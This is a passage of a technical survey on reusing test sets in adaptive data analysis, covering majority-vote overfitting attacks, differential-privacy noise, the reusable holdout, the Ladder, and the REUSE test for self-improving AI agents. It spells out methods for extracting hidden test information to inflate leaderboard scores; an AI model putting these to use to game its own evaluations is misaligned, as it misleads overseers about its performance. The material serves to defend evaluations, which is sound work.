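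$$\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn}.$$

With 10,000 submissions the final program would score about 79%.

Picking the best of the 1,000 random programs would give a score of only about 51.6%. With 1,001 programs fixed in advance, the union bound would put all their scores within 2.3 points of their true values with 95% probability. The final program is 10 points off because it was not fixed in advance. The attacker used each score to decide whether to reverse a program, so the attack could have ended in any of $2^{1000}$ ways. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 18.7 points, which also grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

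Rounding the scores to whole percentage points doesn't stop the attack. About 683 of the programs then show exactly 50%, so the attacker discards them. The other 317 have a larger average edge, and their majority vote scores about 61%.

### The cost of accurate answers

A *statistical query* is a function that gives each item a number between 0 and 1, and its correct answer is the function's average over the population. Submitting a model is a statistical query whose function gives 1 to each item the model handles correctly and 0 to the rest. Queries are *adaptive* if each one may depend on earlier answers. The evaluator wants all $k$ answers to be within $\alpha$ of the correct answers.

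Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, compare the sample sizes that different methods need, and add a better method of their own. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, which first appeared in 2024, give the error when the evaluator simply publishes rounded averages. The table leaves out constants and, except in the first row, logarithms:

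| Queries and method | Sample size | Effect of 100 times as many queries |
|---|---:|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | $\log k/\alpha^2$ | adds a fixed number of items |
| Adaptive, a fresh sample for each | $k/\alpha^2$ | 100 times as many items |
| Adaptive, rounded averages | $k/\alpha^2$ | 100 times as many items |
| Adaptive, averages plus noise | $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ | 10 times as many items |
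| Adaptive, the 2026 method | $\sqrt k/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$ | at most 10 times as many items |

Answering 1,000 queries to within 3 points requires about 5,900 items under the union bound if all the queries are fixed in advance. Using a fresh sample of that size for each query would require about 5.9 million items. The third row requires rounded scores because a score with unlimited decimal places could encode the whole sample in one answer.

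The bias depends on the number of rounds as well as the number of queries. The majority vote needs only two rounds, since the attacker can choose all 1,000 random programs before seeing any score. An evaluator who knew this could remove the bias by scoring the final program on a second sample. With $r$ rounds, a suitable method keeps the error to about $r\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Liu and colleagues tested an analysis that ran 400 queries together and then one that depended on all the answers, and splitting the data gave the smallest error. When each of 400 queries depended on the ones before, adding noise worked better than splitting.

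### Why noise protects the sample

Suppose the evaluator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to each published score. The noise then mostly determines whether the attacker reverses a program. The average edge per program falls from 0.4 points to 0.1, and the final program scores about 52.4% on the test questions instead of 60%. Submitting the same program several times to average out the noise doesn't help, because each repeat uses up a submission.

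The protection has a price, since honest developers now get scores with an error four times the sampling error. When the noise $\sigma$ is large, the attack's bias is about $\sqrt k/(2\pi n\sigma)$. More noise reduces the bias but makes each answer less accurate, and the two errors are equal at

$$\sigma=\frac{k^{1/4}}{\sqrt{2\pi n}},$$

or about 2.2 points here. For a fixed accuracy, $n$ must therefore grow with $\sqrt k$.

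Noise of this order works against every attack, and the proof uses *differential privacy*. A procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if replacing one item in its data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ plus $\delta$. Suppose the developers see only noisy scores from a sample $S$ and then choose a query $q_S$. Let $x_i$ be an item in $S$, let $x'$ be a fresh item, and let $S'$ be $S$ with $x_i$ replaced by $x'$. Then

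$$\mathbb E[q_S(x_i)]\;\le\;e^\varepsilon\,\mathbb E[q_{S'}(x_i)]+\delta\;=\;e^\varepsilon\,\mathbb E[q_S(x')]+\delta.$$

The first step follows from the definition of privacy. The second holds because $x_i$ is a fresh item for $S'$, just as $x'$ is for $S$. So on average the chosen query's sample mean exceeds its population mean by at most a little more than $\varepsilon+\delta$. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) quotes a stronger result, the *transfer theorem*. If the answers stay within $\alpha$ of the sample means and the procedure has a privacy parameter of $\alpha$, then with high probability they are also within a constant multiple of $\alpha$ of the population means.

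Changing one of the $n$ test items moves an average by at most $1/n$. As Gribelyuk and colleagues explain, $k$ answers with noise of size $\sigma$ give a total $\varepsilon$ of about $\sqrt k/(n\sigma)$. The total grows with $\sqrt k$ because each noisy answer shifts the evidence about an item in a partly random direction, so the evidence accumulates like a random walk. Setting both $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ to $\alpha$ gives $n=\sqrt k/\alpha^2$.

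The noise has to be unpredictable. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a sample of size $n$, an attacker with unlimited computing power can force any deterministic method to give inaccurate answers after about $n$ queries, ignoring logarithms, while random noise can keep answers accurate for about $n^2$. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, pseudorandom noise generated from the sample itself is enough against attackers with realistic computing power.

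### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, which adds noise to a reported score only when needed. The evaluator has two sets of items, one that developers can see and one that stays hidden. For each model, the evaluator compares the scores on the two sets, adding some noise to the comparison. If the scores roughly agree, the evaluator reports the score on the visible set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator reports the hidden score with noise added.

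Suppose the majority-vote attack is run with 10,000 items in each set and a threshold of 3 points. Each random program's visible and hidden scores almost always differ by less than the threshold, so the attacker receives the visible scores, which contain almost no information about the hidden items. The final program scores 60% on the visible set and 50% on the hidden one, so the evaluator reports roughly 50%.

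Privacy loss depends mainly on the number of disagreements, so the evaluator can use the hidden set to check a very large number of models as long as few of them overfit the visible items. Each disagreement reveals a little about the hidden set, so the evaluator has to replace the set after a fixed number of disagreements. An attacker can reach that limit on purpose by submitting models that have memorised visible answers.

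### What no method can avoid

Hardt and Ullman in 2014 and Steinke and Ullman in 2015 showed that the required sample size must grow with $\sqrt k$. In its current form, their lower bound is about $\sqrt k/\alpha$ items for $k$ adaptive answers within $\alpha$, if the number of possible items is unlimited.

The proof constructs an attack. Every possible item has its own secret key, and the attacker encrypts each query so that the evaluator can read its values only on the sampled items, so an accurate answer must depend on those values. For each item, the attacker adds up how well its values match the answers, until the totals distinguish the sampled items from the rest. The last query assigns 1 to the sampled items and 0 to all others. This method uses fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers designed to trace pirated copies.

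Real developers don't hold secret keys to the test items. But according to Cohen and colleagues, later work found that a limit of about $n^2$ queries remains even when the attacker doesn't choose the population. This limit still concerns someone trying to cause errors, so it doesn't estimate how much ordinary development overfits.

For a margin of 3 points, the lower bound of $\sqrt k/\alpha$ was about 33 times smaller than the $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ that simple noise requires. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) narrowed the gap in some cases. When there are only $|\mathcal X|$ possible items, slow methods based on privacy need about $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal X|}\,\log k/\alpha^3$ items. The paper proved that this is nearly the best possible for methods whose answers are close to both the sample averages and the population averages. For unlimited domains, it gave an attack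 with far fewer rounds, but the lower bound in terms of the total number of queries was still only $\sqrt k/\alpha$. It left open whether methods that only need to be accurate for the population could do better than simple noise.

The 2026 method of Gribelyuk and colleagues avoids the extra factor of $1/\alpha$ because its answers don't have to match the plain sample average. It divides the sample into several blocks, answers each query with a weighted average over the first block plus noise, and uses each later block to check the one before it. If the results from two neighbouring blocks differ too much, the method adjusts the blocks' weights to bring the results closer, except that the last block always keeps equal weights. Later blocks need fewer corrections, so they reveal less about their items and can be used to keep the earlier ones accurate.

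This nearly matches the lower bound, and there is a machine-checked version of the proofs. But the theorem omits powers of logarithms, so it doesn't give the number of items a laboratory would need, and simple noise may still work better at realistic sample sizes.

### Many metrics for each model

A laboratory that reports $d$ metrics for each of $k$ models gives up to $dk$ adaptive answers, so 50 metrics for 40 versions of a model give up to 2,000. If the laboratory adds simple noise to each answer, it needs a sample $\sqrt{50}$ (about seven) times as large as it would for one metric per model. An index that anyone can calculate from the published metrics adds no answers, and a leaderboard that publishes only new records gives fewer.

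All 50 metrics for one version can share a fresh sample because developers see none of the results until the version is finished. The required sample size then grows only logarithmically with the number of metrics. Ignoring constants and logarithms, fresh samples for 40 versions require 40 times as much data as a single sample, while reusing one sample and adding simple noise to the reported results requires $\sqrt{2{,}000}\approx45$ times as much. Simple noise therefore needs less data than fresh samples only when there are more versions than metrics. With one metric and 40 versions, it would need about 6 times as much data as a single sample.

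### Samples with unequal weights

These sample sizes assume that every sampled item counts equally. In an inverse-probability estimate, one item can move the mean by the largest weight times the range of scores, divided by the size of the bank (*The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data*, 2024). In the earlier design for three metrics, an unflagged transcript has an inclusion probability of 0.01 and therefore a weight of 100, so it can move the estimated mean by $100/10{,}000=0.01$. In a uniform sample of 296, it could move the mean by 0.0034. Applying this formula to a reused test set is an inference, but it suggests that the weighted sample needs about three times as much noise as the uniform one for the same protection.

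The majority-vote attack points the same way. Let $w_i$ be the share of the estimated mean that rests on sampled item $i$. The calculation for equal weights carries over, and the overstatement becomes about

$$\frac1\pi\sqrt{k\sum_iw_i^2}.$$

The weighted sample behaves as if it had $1/\sum_iw_i^2$ items. With about 200 flagged and 96 unflagged items, its effective size is 104 instead of 296. If the items were yes-or-no questions, 30 random programs would be enough to reach about 66% accuracy on the weighted sample, compared with 60% on a uniform one.

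Neither sample can support many protected answers. For 100 answers with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the noise formula gives noise of about 7 points for the uniform sample and 20 for the weighted one, far too much to measure a behaviour that occurs in 2% of transcripts. Raising the lowest inclusion probability to 0.02 would halve the noise for the weighted sample but would require 96 more readings. *Differentially Private Finite Population Estimation via Survey Weight Regularization* (2024) instead shrinks the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces bias. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) scales the noise to how much a query's scores vary, which could help with rare behaviours because most of their scores are zero.

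Research on *sketches*, small summaries that give approximate answers about large data sets, comes closest to the multi-objective case. Many sketches are bottom-k samples, which keep the items with the lowest random numbers. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on these sketches that uses queries about the sizes of random sets. Whenever the answer is "large", the attacker gives every item in the set a point. Items with unusually many points probably have low random numbers, so the attacker adds them to all later sets. Eventually the sketch can no longer tell large sets from small ones. About $k^2$ queries defeat any estimator that uses a sketch of size $k$. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) proves a similar limit for sketches that estimate the length of a vector, and shows that the attack needs fewer queries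 when the answers must be more accurate.

The limit can be less severe when each item affects few answers. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer, 2025) gives estimators that handle an exponential number of queries if each item takes part in at most about $k^2$ of them. In the version for statistical queries, only the queries on which an item scores 1 count toward its cap, and the method drops the item once it reaches the cap. Simulations showed gains of 12 to 100 times. This may suit safety metrics, since most transcripts score 0 on most harms. However, the method would first drop the transcripts that fail most often, which rare-harm metrics depend on.

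### Tools that track reuse

An evaluator who knows the number of adaptive rounds can more easily choose between fresh samples and noise. AdaptFun, a tool from Liu and colleagues, calculates an upper limit on that number from an analysis program before the program runs. It builds a graph of which variables depend on which, bounds how often the program can reach each one, and searches for the path with the most queries. For example, the correct number is two for a program that runs any number of queries together and then one more based on their answers.

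*TACET* (Abuah, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that works inside Python and tracks claims instead of rounds. The tool gives an analyst a budget for statistical claims. The analyst stakes part of the budget on each claim and earns some back if the claim is supported. If the analyst selects items by looking at outcomes, such as the tasks that one system failed, TACET records this permanently and blocks the easier tests meant for comparisons planned in advance.

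In an example using the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, an analyst claims that the first entry beats the second, third and fourth. TACET supports none of these claims. For the third, the p-value is 0.34, while the threshold has fallen to 0.003. The number of supported claims depends heavily on their order. Testing the leaderboard's 8,911 possible comparisons by rank or submission date supports none, while testing them in random order can support several hundred.

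Both tools track only what passes through the analysis code. If developers read a score, change the training data and submit a new model, the tools can't detect that the new model depends on the earlier score. TACET's budget also limits false claims but doesn't correct biased scores. The majority-vote program scored 60% on 10,000 questions, which is 20 standard errors above chance, so a claim that it beats guessing would pass almost any threshold.

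## Reporting only improvements when there is one score

The majority-vote attack works because the evaluator returns a score for every submission. Many leaderboards don't need to return every score, because their readers mainly want to know how good the best model is. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that an evaluator who reports only the best score so far can reuse a test set for a very large number of submissions.

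### The Ladder

The evaluator first chooses a step size $\eta$, such as 5 percentage points, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's score on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the published record by more than $\eta$, publish it as the new record, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

Suppose the evaluator applies this rule to the attacker with 1,000 random programs and 10,000 hidden questions. The first program scores about 50%, so the evaluator publishes 50%. The other 999 score between about 48% and 52%, so the evaluator reports 50% for each of them too. The attacker can't tell which programs to reverse, and the final majority vote is right on about half of both the hidden questions and fresh ones.

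The Ladder aims to keep the published record $R_t$ close to the true score of the best model submitted so far. If $V(f_i)$ is the true score of the $i$-th model, the *leaderboard error* over $k$ submissions is

$$\max_{t\le k}\left|\,\max_{i\le t}V(f_i)-R_t\right|.$$

### Counting the possible histories

A *history* is the full list of the evaluator's replies. A developer's next model can depend on the hidden items only through the history so far. For any one history, we could therefore work out, without looking at the test set, which models the developer would submit. Hoeffding's inequality applies to those models, and a union bound over all possible histories covers the models the developer actually submits.

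There are relatively few histories because the record can rise only about $1/\eta$ times. To describe a history, it is enough to list the rounds in which the record rose and the new values. Blum and Hardt's argument gives at most

$$\left(\frac{4k}{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta+2}$$

histories. With a step of 5 points, this is about $10^{108}$ for 1,000 submissions and $10^{174}$ for a million. When the evaluator published every score, the attack alone could end in $2^{1000}\approx10^{301}$ ways after 1,000 submissions, and a million submissions would raise that to about $10^{301{,}030}$.

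The union bound depends on the logarithm of these numbers. With 10,000 items, the Ladder's error is at most about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million, with 95% probability. For 1,000 submissions, this is only slightly better than the bound of 18.7 points for plain scores. For a million, the bound for plain scores is far above 100 points and therefore uninformative.

A larger step leaves fewer histories but makes the record coarser. With the best step, the error is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance.

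Hardt (2017) proved in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that rules of this kind can't do much better if the records they publish are close to the actual test scores. An attacker who knows the answers to some easy questions can get them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few with each submission. The score keeps passing the record, so the evaluator keeps publishing new information about the hard questions. Adding noise to the comparisons and the records reduces the error to order $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many items.

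### What the Ladder doesn't estimate

The Ladder gives no score for a rejected model. A model 4 points above the record and one 20 points below it get the same reply, so a developer can't tell whether a change nearly worked or did serious damage. Withholding these scores lets the Ladder avoid the $\sqrt k$ factor that comes with answering every query accurately.

The guarantee also depends on who sees the replies, because a developer with $M$ accounts can combine $M$ histories if every team has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder then needs about $M/\varepsilon^3$ items for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms. Blum and Hardt suggest a safer arrangement in which all teams share one Ladder for each rank on the board.

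They also propose a version with no step size to choose. It publishes a new record when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. This heuristic lacks the same proof, but it held up against the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels. They then replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as the original. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this result suggests only that the Ladder would have done no harm there.

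### Returning only the decision

REUSE, the method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), returns even less information. It is meant for AI agents that change their own prompts, code or training and keep the changes that do better on a benchmark. In each round, a *proposer*, such as a language model, suggests $K$ modified versions of the current system. The evaluator tests them on a fixed evaluation set and either promotes one to be the current system or keeps the old one. The proposer receives only this decision, though it can use separate development data freely.

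At an error level of $\alpha=5\%$, REUSE guarantees with 95% probability that every promotion in the run is a true improvement on the population. The evaluation set must be a random sample that was not used to develop the proposer or the first system.

For items scored pass or fail, REUSE uses a *paired sign test*. It looks only at the $M$ items on which the candidate and the current system get different results, and counts the $n_+$ items that the candidate passes. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these items with probability at most one half, so the p-value is

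$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}(M,\tfrac12)\ge n_+\right].$$

With 200 disagreements, the candidate needs 113 wins to pass an ordinary test at the 5% level.

That test isn't valid here, because earlier decisions on the same set shaped the candidate. Sun and colleagues solve this with another count of possible histories. They consider a list of every sequence of decisions that could occur before round $t$, along with the candidates that the proposer would submit after each. The list doesn't depend on the evaluation set, so the test is valid for every comparison on the list. The comparison that actually takes place is on the list, so if the chance of an error anywhere on it is at most 5%, the guarantee holds for any path the run takes.

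With $p$ promotions before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to choose the rounds in which they happened and $K^p$ ways to choose the promoted candidates. Each history leads to $K$ new comparisons. REUSE therefore gives each comparison an error budget of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\alpha\cdot\frac1{t(t+1)}\cdot\frac1{(p+1)(p+2)}\cdot\frac1{K\cdot K^p\cdot\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

The first fraction divides $\alpha$ among the rounds, and the second divides each round's share among the possible numbers of promotions. The first fraction sums to 1 over all rounds, and the second sums to 1 over all possible numbers of promotions. The budgets for all comparisons therefore add up to at most $\alpha$, even if the run never ends.

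Take round 50 after three promotions, with eight candidates a round and $\alpha=0.05$. There are $\binom{49}{3}=18{,}424$ ways to place the promotions and $8^3=512$ ways to choose the candidates, or about 9.4 million histories. The budget for each comparison is

$$\delta_{50,3}=\frac{0.05}{2{,}550\times20\times18{,}424\times8^4}\approx1.3\times10^{-14}.$$

REUSE spends half of this on the sign test and half on a lower limit for the size of the gain. If the two systems disagree on a share $d$ of the population, the smallest gain it can reliably detect with $n$ items is about

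$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

For $d=10\%$, this is 5.7 percentage points with 2,000 items and 2.6 points with 10,000. With 2,000 items, the systems disagree on about 200, and the candidate has to win at least 154 of them.

This strictness is partly unavoidable, since a proposer can learn from decisions alone. It can combine a small real improvement with a random change that doesn't affect true performance, so the candidate passes only if the random change happens to suit the evaluation set. After many promotions, it can combine all the successful random changes into one candidate with no real improvement, and that candidate can pass too. Sun and colleagues prove that for a class of threshold rules, the evidence required must grow roughly in proportion to the number of promotions. Their proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't directly cover pass-or-fail tests.

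### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a data set for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed changes to a classification program for 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates a round. They ran each method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation items and 30 times with 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples.

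The first five methods in the table promote the candidate with the largest gain on the evaluation set, however small. They differ in which earlier systems the proposer sees or edits. The PACE-style method tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style method divides 5% by the 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the starting system:

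| Method | False promotions, 2,000 items | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 items | Final gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of each round | 19.2% | 7.04 | 16.7% | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 19.5% | 6.36 | 16.5% | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 17.6% | 3.89 | 8.3% | 4.03 |
| Elite | 20.7% | 6.72 | 14.4% | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 19.2% | 6.46 | 11.8% | 6.37 |
| PACE-style | 2.1% | 6.45 | 1.2% | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 0% | 2.35 | 0% | 6.90 |
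| REUSE | 0% | 7.02 | 0% | 7.19 |

REUSE made 97 promotions with the smaller set and 177 with the larger one, none of them false. The other methods' false promotions did little lasting harm. The simplest method, which promotes the best of each round, made 75 false promotions with 2,000 items, but its final result still matched REUSE's. The evaluation set overstated that method's final gain by only about 0.4 points.

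The experiment also doesn't show that the correction for histories was necessary. The Bonferroni-style method made no false promotions either, even though it let the proposer see scores and doesn't account for adaptive dependence.

REUSE's high final gain with 2,000 items owes much to a screening step that the other methods lacked. It first tried candidates on 20,000 development examples and sent only promising ones to the evaluation set. In ten further runs with 2,000 items, it made about four tests in each. If only tests count as rounds and each has one candidate, the budget for the fifth test after three promotions is about $2\times10^{-5}$, and the detectable gain falls from 5.7 points to 3.4. A variant that tested one candidate in every round made only 30 promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 items, again with none false.

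A separate comparison better isolates the effect of the test. Sun and colleagues weakened the screening so that more poor candidates got through, and used 10,000 evaluation items. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement. Without the test, the same procedure made six false promotions.

REUSE can also give a lower limit on total progress by comparing the final system directly with the first one, using a separate error budget. The limit averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 items and 5.3 with 10,000, and it was below the true gain in all 60 runs.

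All of this evidence comes from one score on one classification task, which is much simpler than judging an agent's work. The proposer also gets no diagnostic feedback from the evaluation set. If developers read the failed items to see what went wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, so they need separate development data for that.

### A rule for several safety metrics

Sun and colleagues leave safety and cost metrics to future work, but their argument suggests that a rule for such metrics would need a tolerance for small declines and a large test sample. Suppose the laboratory wants to promote a candidate only if none of five safety metrics declines. No finite sample can confirm that a metric hasn't declined at all, and a candidate that leaves every metric unchanged would almost never pass a strict test. The laboratory therefore has to allow some decline, such as one percentage point. With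 the budget of $1.3\times10^{-14}$ and 10% disagreement, ruling out a decline of more than one point takes about 65,000 items. With 2% disagreement, it still takes at least 13,000.

Small permitted declines can also add up. After six promotions, a metric could have fallen by six points without breaking the rule. Comparing each candidate's safety metrics with those of the starting system would prevent this.

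Requiring all five tests to pass doesn't by itself reduce the error budget for each test. If a candidate is unacceptable on some metric, the evaluator promotes it only if the test for that metric wrongly passes it, which has probability at most $\delta_{t,p}$. The number of histories doesn't grow either, as long as the proposer receives only the overall decision. The drawback is that any of the five tests can now reject a good candidate.

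The budget does shrink if the rule also requires an improvement on any one of the five metrics and the evaluator names that metric. Each promotion then has $5K$ possible outcomes instead of $K$, and five times as many chances of a false improvement. In the example, the budget for each improvement test falls by a factor of $5^4=625$, to about $2\times10^{-17}$. Detecting the same gain then takes only about 20% more items.

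Explaining rejections requires far more test items, because most rounds end in a rejection. If the evaluator reports which of the five tests failed, each rejection has 31 possible forms. With one candidate a round, the 46 rejections before round 50 multiply the number of histories by $31^{46}$, or nearly $10^{69}$. The laboratory would need about 7.5 times as many items to detect the same gain.

Combining the metrics into one index with fixed weights would avoid these additional drawbacks. As Allouah and Duchi point out, a leaderboard with a single fixed weighting is equivalent to one with a single score, however many criteria it combines. But in such an index, a large improvement on one safety metric could hide a decline on another.

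## Why several criteria make a leaderboard harder to reuse

A fixed index also applies the same weights for every reader, though readers want different things from a model. A school choosing a tutor and a bank choosing a coding assistant would weight the same scores differently, and some leaderboards let them. *Dynaboard* (2021) re-ranks models whenever a user changes the weights on accuracy, memory and speed. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built an interface for weighting the kinds of prompts on LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. These weights can greatly change a model's rank. In their data, the model minimax-m1 came 19th overall and first in mathematics.

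Allouah and Duchi study how this choice affects a test set that developers use repeatedly. The Ladder is safe because a single ranking can have only a few new records. Every other way of weighting the criteria adds a ranking with its own records. Many more submissions can then set a record, and developers learn something about the hidden items from each one.

### A leaderboard with many weightings

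Suppose a model $f$ has $d$ losses on each item, one for each criterion. Each loss is between 0 and 1, and lower is better. The model's *profile* $R(f)$ lists its average loss on each criterion over the population. A *weighting* $w$ consists of $d$ non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the model's score under $w$ is the weighted average of its losses.

In round $t$, a developer submits a model $f_t$ and a user requests a weighting $w_t$. Both choices may depend on everything published so far. The evaluator replies with one number, an estimate of

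$$V_t(w_t)=\min_{s\le t}\;\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_{t,j}\,R_j(f_s),$$

which is the best score that any model so far has under the requested weighting. The evaluator succeeds if all $k$ replies are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with high probability. If users may request only one weighting, this is the problem that the Ladder solves.

Most leaderboards publish much more than this, such as a full row of scores for each model. Anyone with accurate rows can calculate the best score under any weighting. A test set too small to give accurate best scores is therefore also too small to give accurate rows.

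### Frontier capacity

*Frontier capacity* is the largest number of profiles that can become best one after another, each by a margin of at least $\gamma$ under some permitted weighting. In a sequence $b_1,b_2,\dots$ of such profiles, every $b_t$ after the first has a weighting $w_t$ with

$$\sum_j w_{t,j}\,(b_{s,j}-b_{t,j})\ge\gamma\qquad\text{for every earlier }s.$$

The definition includes a margin because an evaluator's answers have some error, and an improvement much smaller than that error reveals little.

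Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria and three profiles, which arrive in this order:

| Profile | Score with equal weights | Score on the second criterion alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the second profile beats the first by 0.1. The third would not set a record with equal weights, but it beats both others by at least 0.3 on the second criterion alone. All three can therefore become best in turn by a margin of 0.1.

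With a single criterion, the capacity is $1+\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor$, because the best loss starts at 1 or less and falls by at least $\gamma$ each time. Several criteria allow far more. Suppose each model has a loss of 0 on half of the criteria and 1 on the other half. If a user divides the weight equally among one model's good criteria, that model scores 0. Any other model scores at least one third, as long as the two have at most two thirds of their good criteria in common. The theory of error-correcting codes supplies large collections of such models:

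| Criteria | Capacity if users compare one criterion at a time | Capacity if users may choose any weighting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 19 | at least 20 |
| 12 | 37 | at least 132 |
| 24 | 73 | at least 2,576 |

Each of these models is best by a margin of one third of the whole scale, which is too large to mistake for noise. Allouah and Duchi prove that this exponential growth in $d$ also occurs at smaller margins, using profiles that lie on a curved surface. The growth can't be faster than exponential, because any two profiles in a sequence must differ by at least $\gamma$ on some criterion, which limits the capacity to $(1+\lceil1/\gamma\rceil)^d$.

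### How each new leader reveals an answer

An attacker can use such a sequence to make the leaderboard answer statistical queries, even though it only reports the best score. Let $g_t$ be a query that gives each item a number between $-1$ and 1. For example, it could be 1 where a random program's guess is right and $-1$ where it is wrong. The attacker submits a model whose loss on each criterion is

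$$(1-2\rho)\,b_{t,j}+\rho\,(1+g_t),\qquad\rho=\frac\gamma4,$$

and requests the weighting $w_t$ that makes $b_t$ best.

The query adds the same amount to every criterion, and so to the weighted score, because the weights add up to 1. This changes the score by at most $2\rho$, which is too little to close the gap to earlier models. The new model is therefore best under $w_t$ whatever the query's answer is, so the published score must be the new model's. The attacker knows every other term in that score, so they subtract those terms and divide by $\rho$ to recover the query's answer.

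The second profile in the example has $\gamma=0.1$ and $\rho=0.025$. Its score under equal weights lies between 0.38 and 0.43, while the first model's lies between 0.475 and 0.525. If the evaluator publishes 0.41, the query's average is $(0.41-0.405)/0.025=0.2$, so the random program is right on 60% of items. An error of 0.005 in the published score would shift the query's average by 0.2. The attack therefore works only if the margin is several times larger than the leaderboard's error.

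The attacker can repeat this until the capacity runs out. A leaderboard that replies accurately for $k$ rounds therefore answers a number of adaptive queries accurately, equal to the smaller of $k$ and the frontier capacity. Its test set must grow at least as fast as the square root of that number, by the lower bound in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014).

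The attacker can choose all the weightings before seeing any score, so requiring users to register their weightings in advance would not help if the list is long. The attack works even with ordinary classifiers whose answers are each marked right or wrong.

### From log k to the square root of k

If users may request any weighting, and the accuracy and failure probability are fixed, the smallest sufficient test set $n_\star$ satisfies

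$$c\left[\log k+\min\{\sqrt k,\,e^{cd}\}\right]\;\le\;n_\star\;\le\;C\min\left\{e^{Cd}(\log k+d),\;\sqrt k\right\}$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. For any fixed number of criteria, $n_\star$ grows only like $\log k$, as it does for models fixed in advance. But the number multiplying $\log k$ may be exponential in $d$. Once $d$ is a large enough multiple of $\log k$, the test set must grow like $\sqrt k$. At that point, reporting only the best score saves nothing, up to a constant, compared with answering every adaptive query. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt k$ by about 32.

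The theorem doesn't give useful constants, but the construction behind it suggests roughly how many criteria are involved. At a margin of about 2 percentage points, the proof guarantees that the capacity doubles with every five or six extra criteria. A computer search improved on this guarantee, finding 4,096 suitable profiles with 36 criteria.

Allouah and Duchi used those profiles to simulate an attack on a leaderboard with 2,000 test items. The attacker submitted random programs that are right half the time. Each new best score revealed how well one program happened to fit the sample, and the attacker then combined the programs that fit well by majority vote. With 4,096 submissions, the 90th percentile of the leaderboard's error was more than four times as large as under a single weighting. The attack was weaker with fewer criteria because there were fewer profiles to hide queries in.

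### Publishing only the winner's name

An evaluator can't remove the $\sqrt k$ dependence by withholding the scores and naming only a model that is best or nearly best, because an attacker can still recover a query's answer by binary search.

For each comparison, the attacker takes a fresh profile from the sequence and submits two models based on it, one containing the query and the other containing a constant, such as 0 for the first comparison. All earlier models are too far behind to win, so the attacker learns from the winner whether the query's average is above or below the constant, apart from a small error. The attacker then chooses the next constant to halve the remaining range. Five comparisons reduce the range from 2 to about 0.06, plus an allowance for the evaluator's error. At a fixed accuracy, this multiplies the number of submissions by a constant factor, so the required test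 set still grows like $\sqrt k$ when there are enough criteria.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

The cost is much lower if users may only ask which model is best on a single criterion. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), which covers safety as well as capability, lets users sort models by any one metric. If that is the only comparison available, the capacity is

$$1+d\left\lfloor\frac1\gamma\right\rfloor,$$

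because the record on each criterion can fall by $\gamma$ at most $\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor$ times. The capacity grows linearly with $d$, so the lower bound reaches $\sqrt k$ only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Suppose the laboratory tracks 50 harmful behaviours and publishes only the lowest rate achieved so far for each. At a margin of 5 percentage points, the capacity is 1,001, compared with 21 for one metric. The square root of the capacity, which sets the adaptive part of the lower bound, is about seven times as large as it is for one metric. This increase matters, but it is not exponential in the number of metrics.

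The saving depends on publishing only the records, meaning the lowest rate for each harm. The lowest rate of misreporting may belong to one model and the lowest rate of switching off monitors to another, so a reader can't work out any single model's harm index from the records. If the laboratory publishes all 50 rates for each model, readers can apply any weighting, and the exponential capacity applies. A table with a separate column for every harm therefore supports every weighted ranking, even though it looks like separate reporting.

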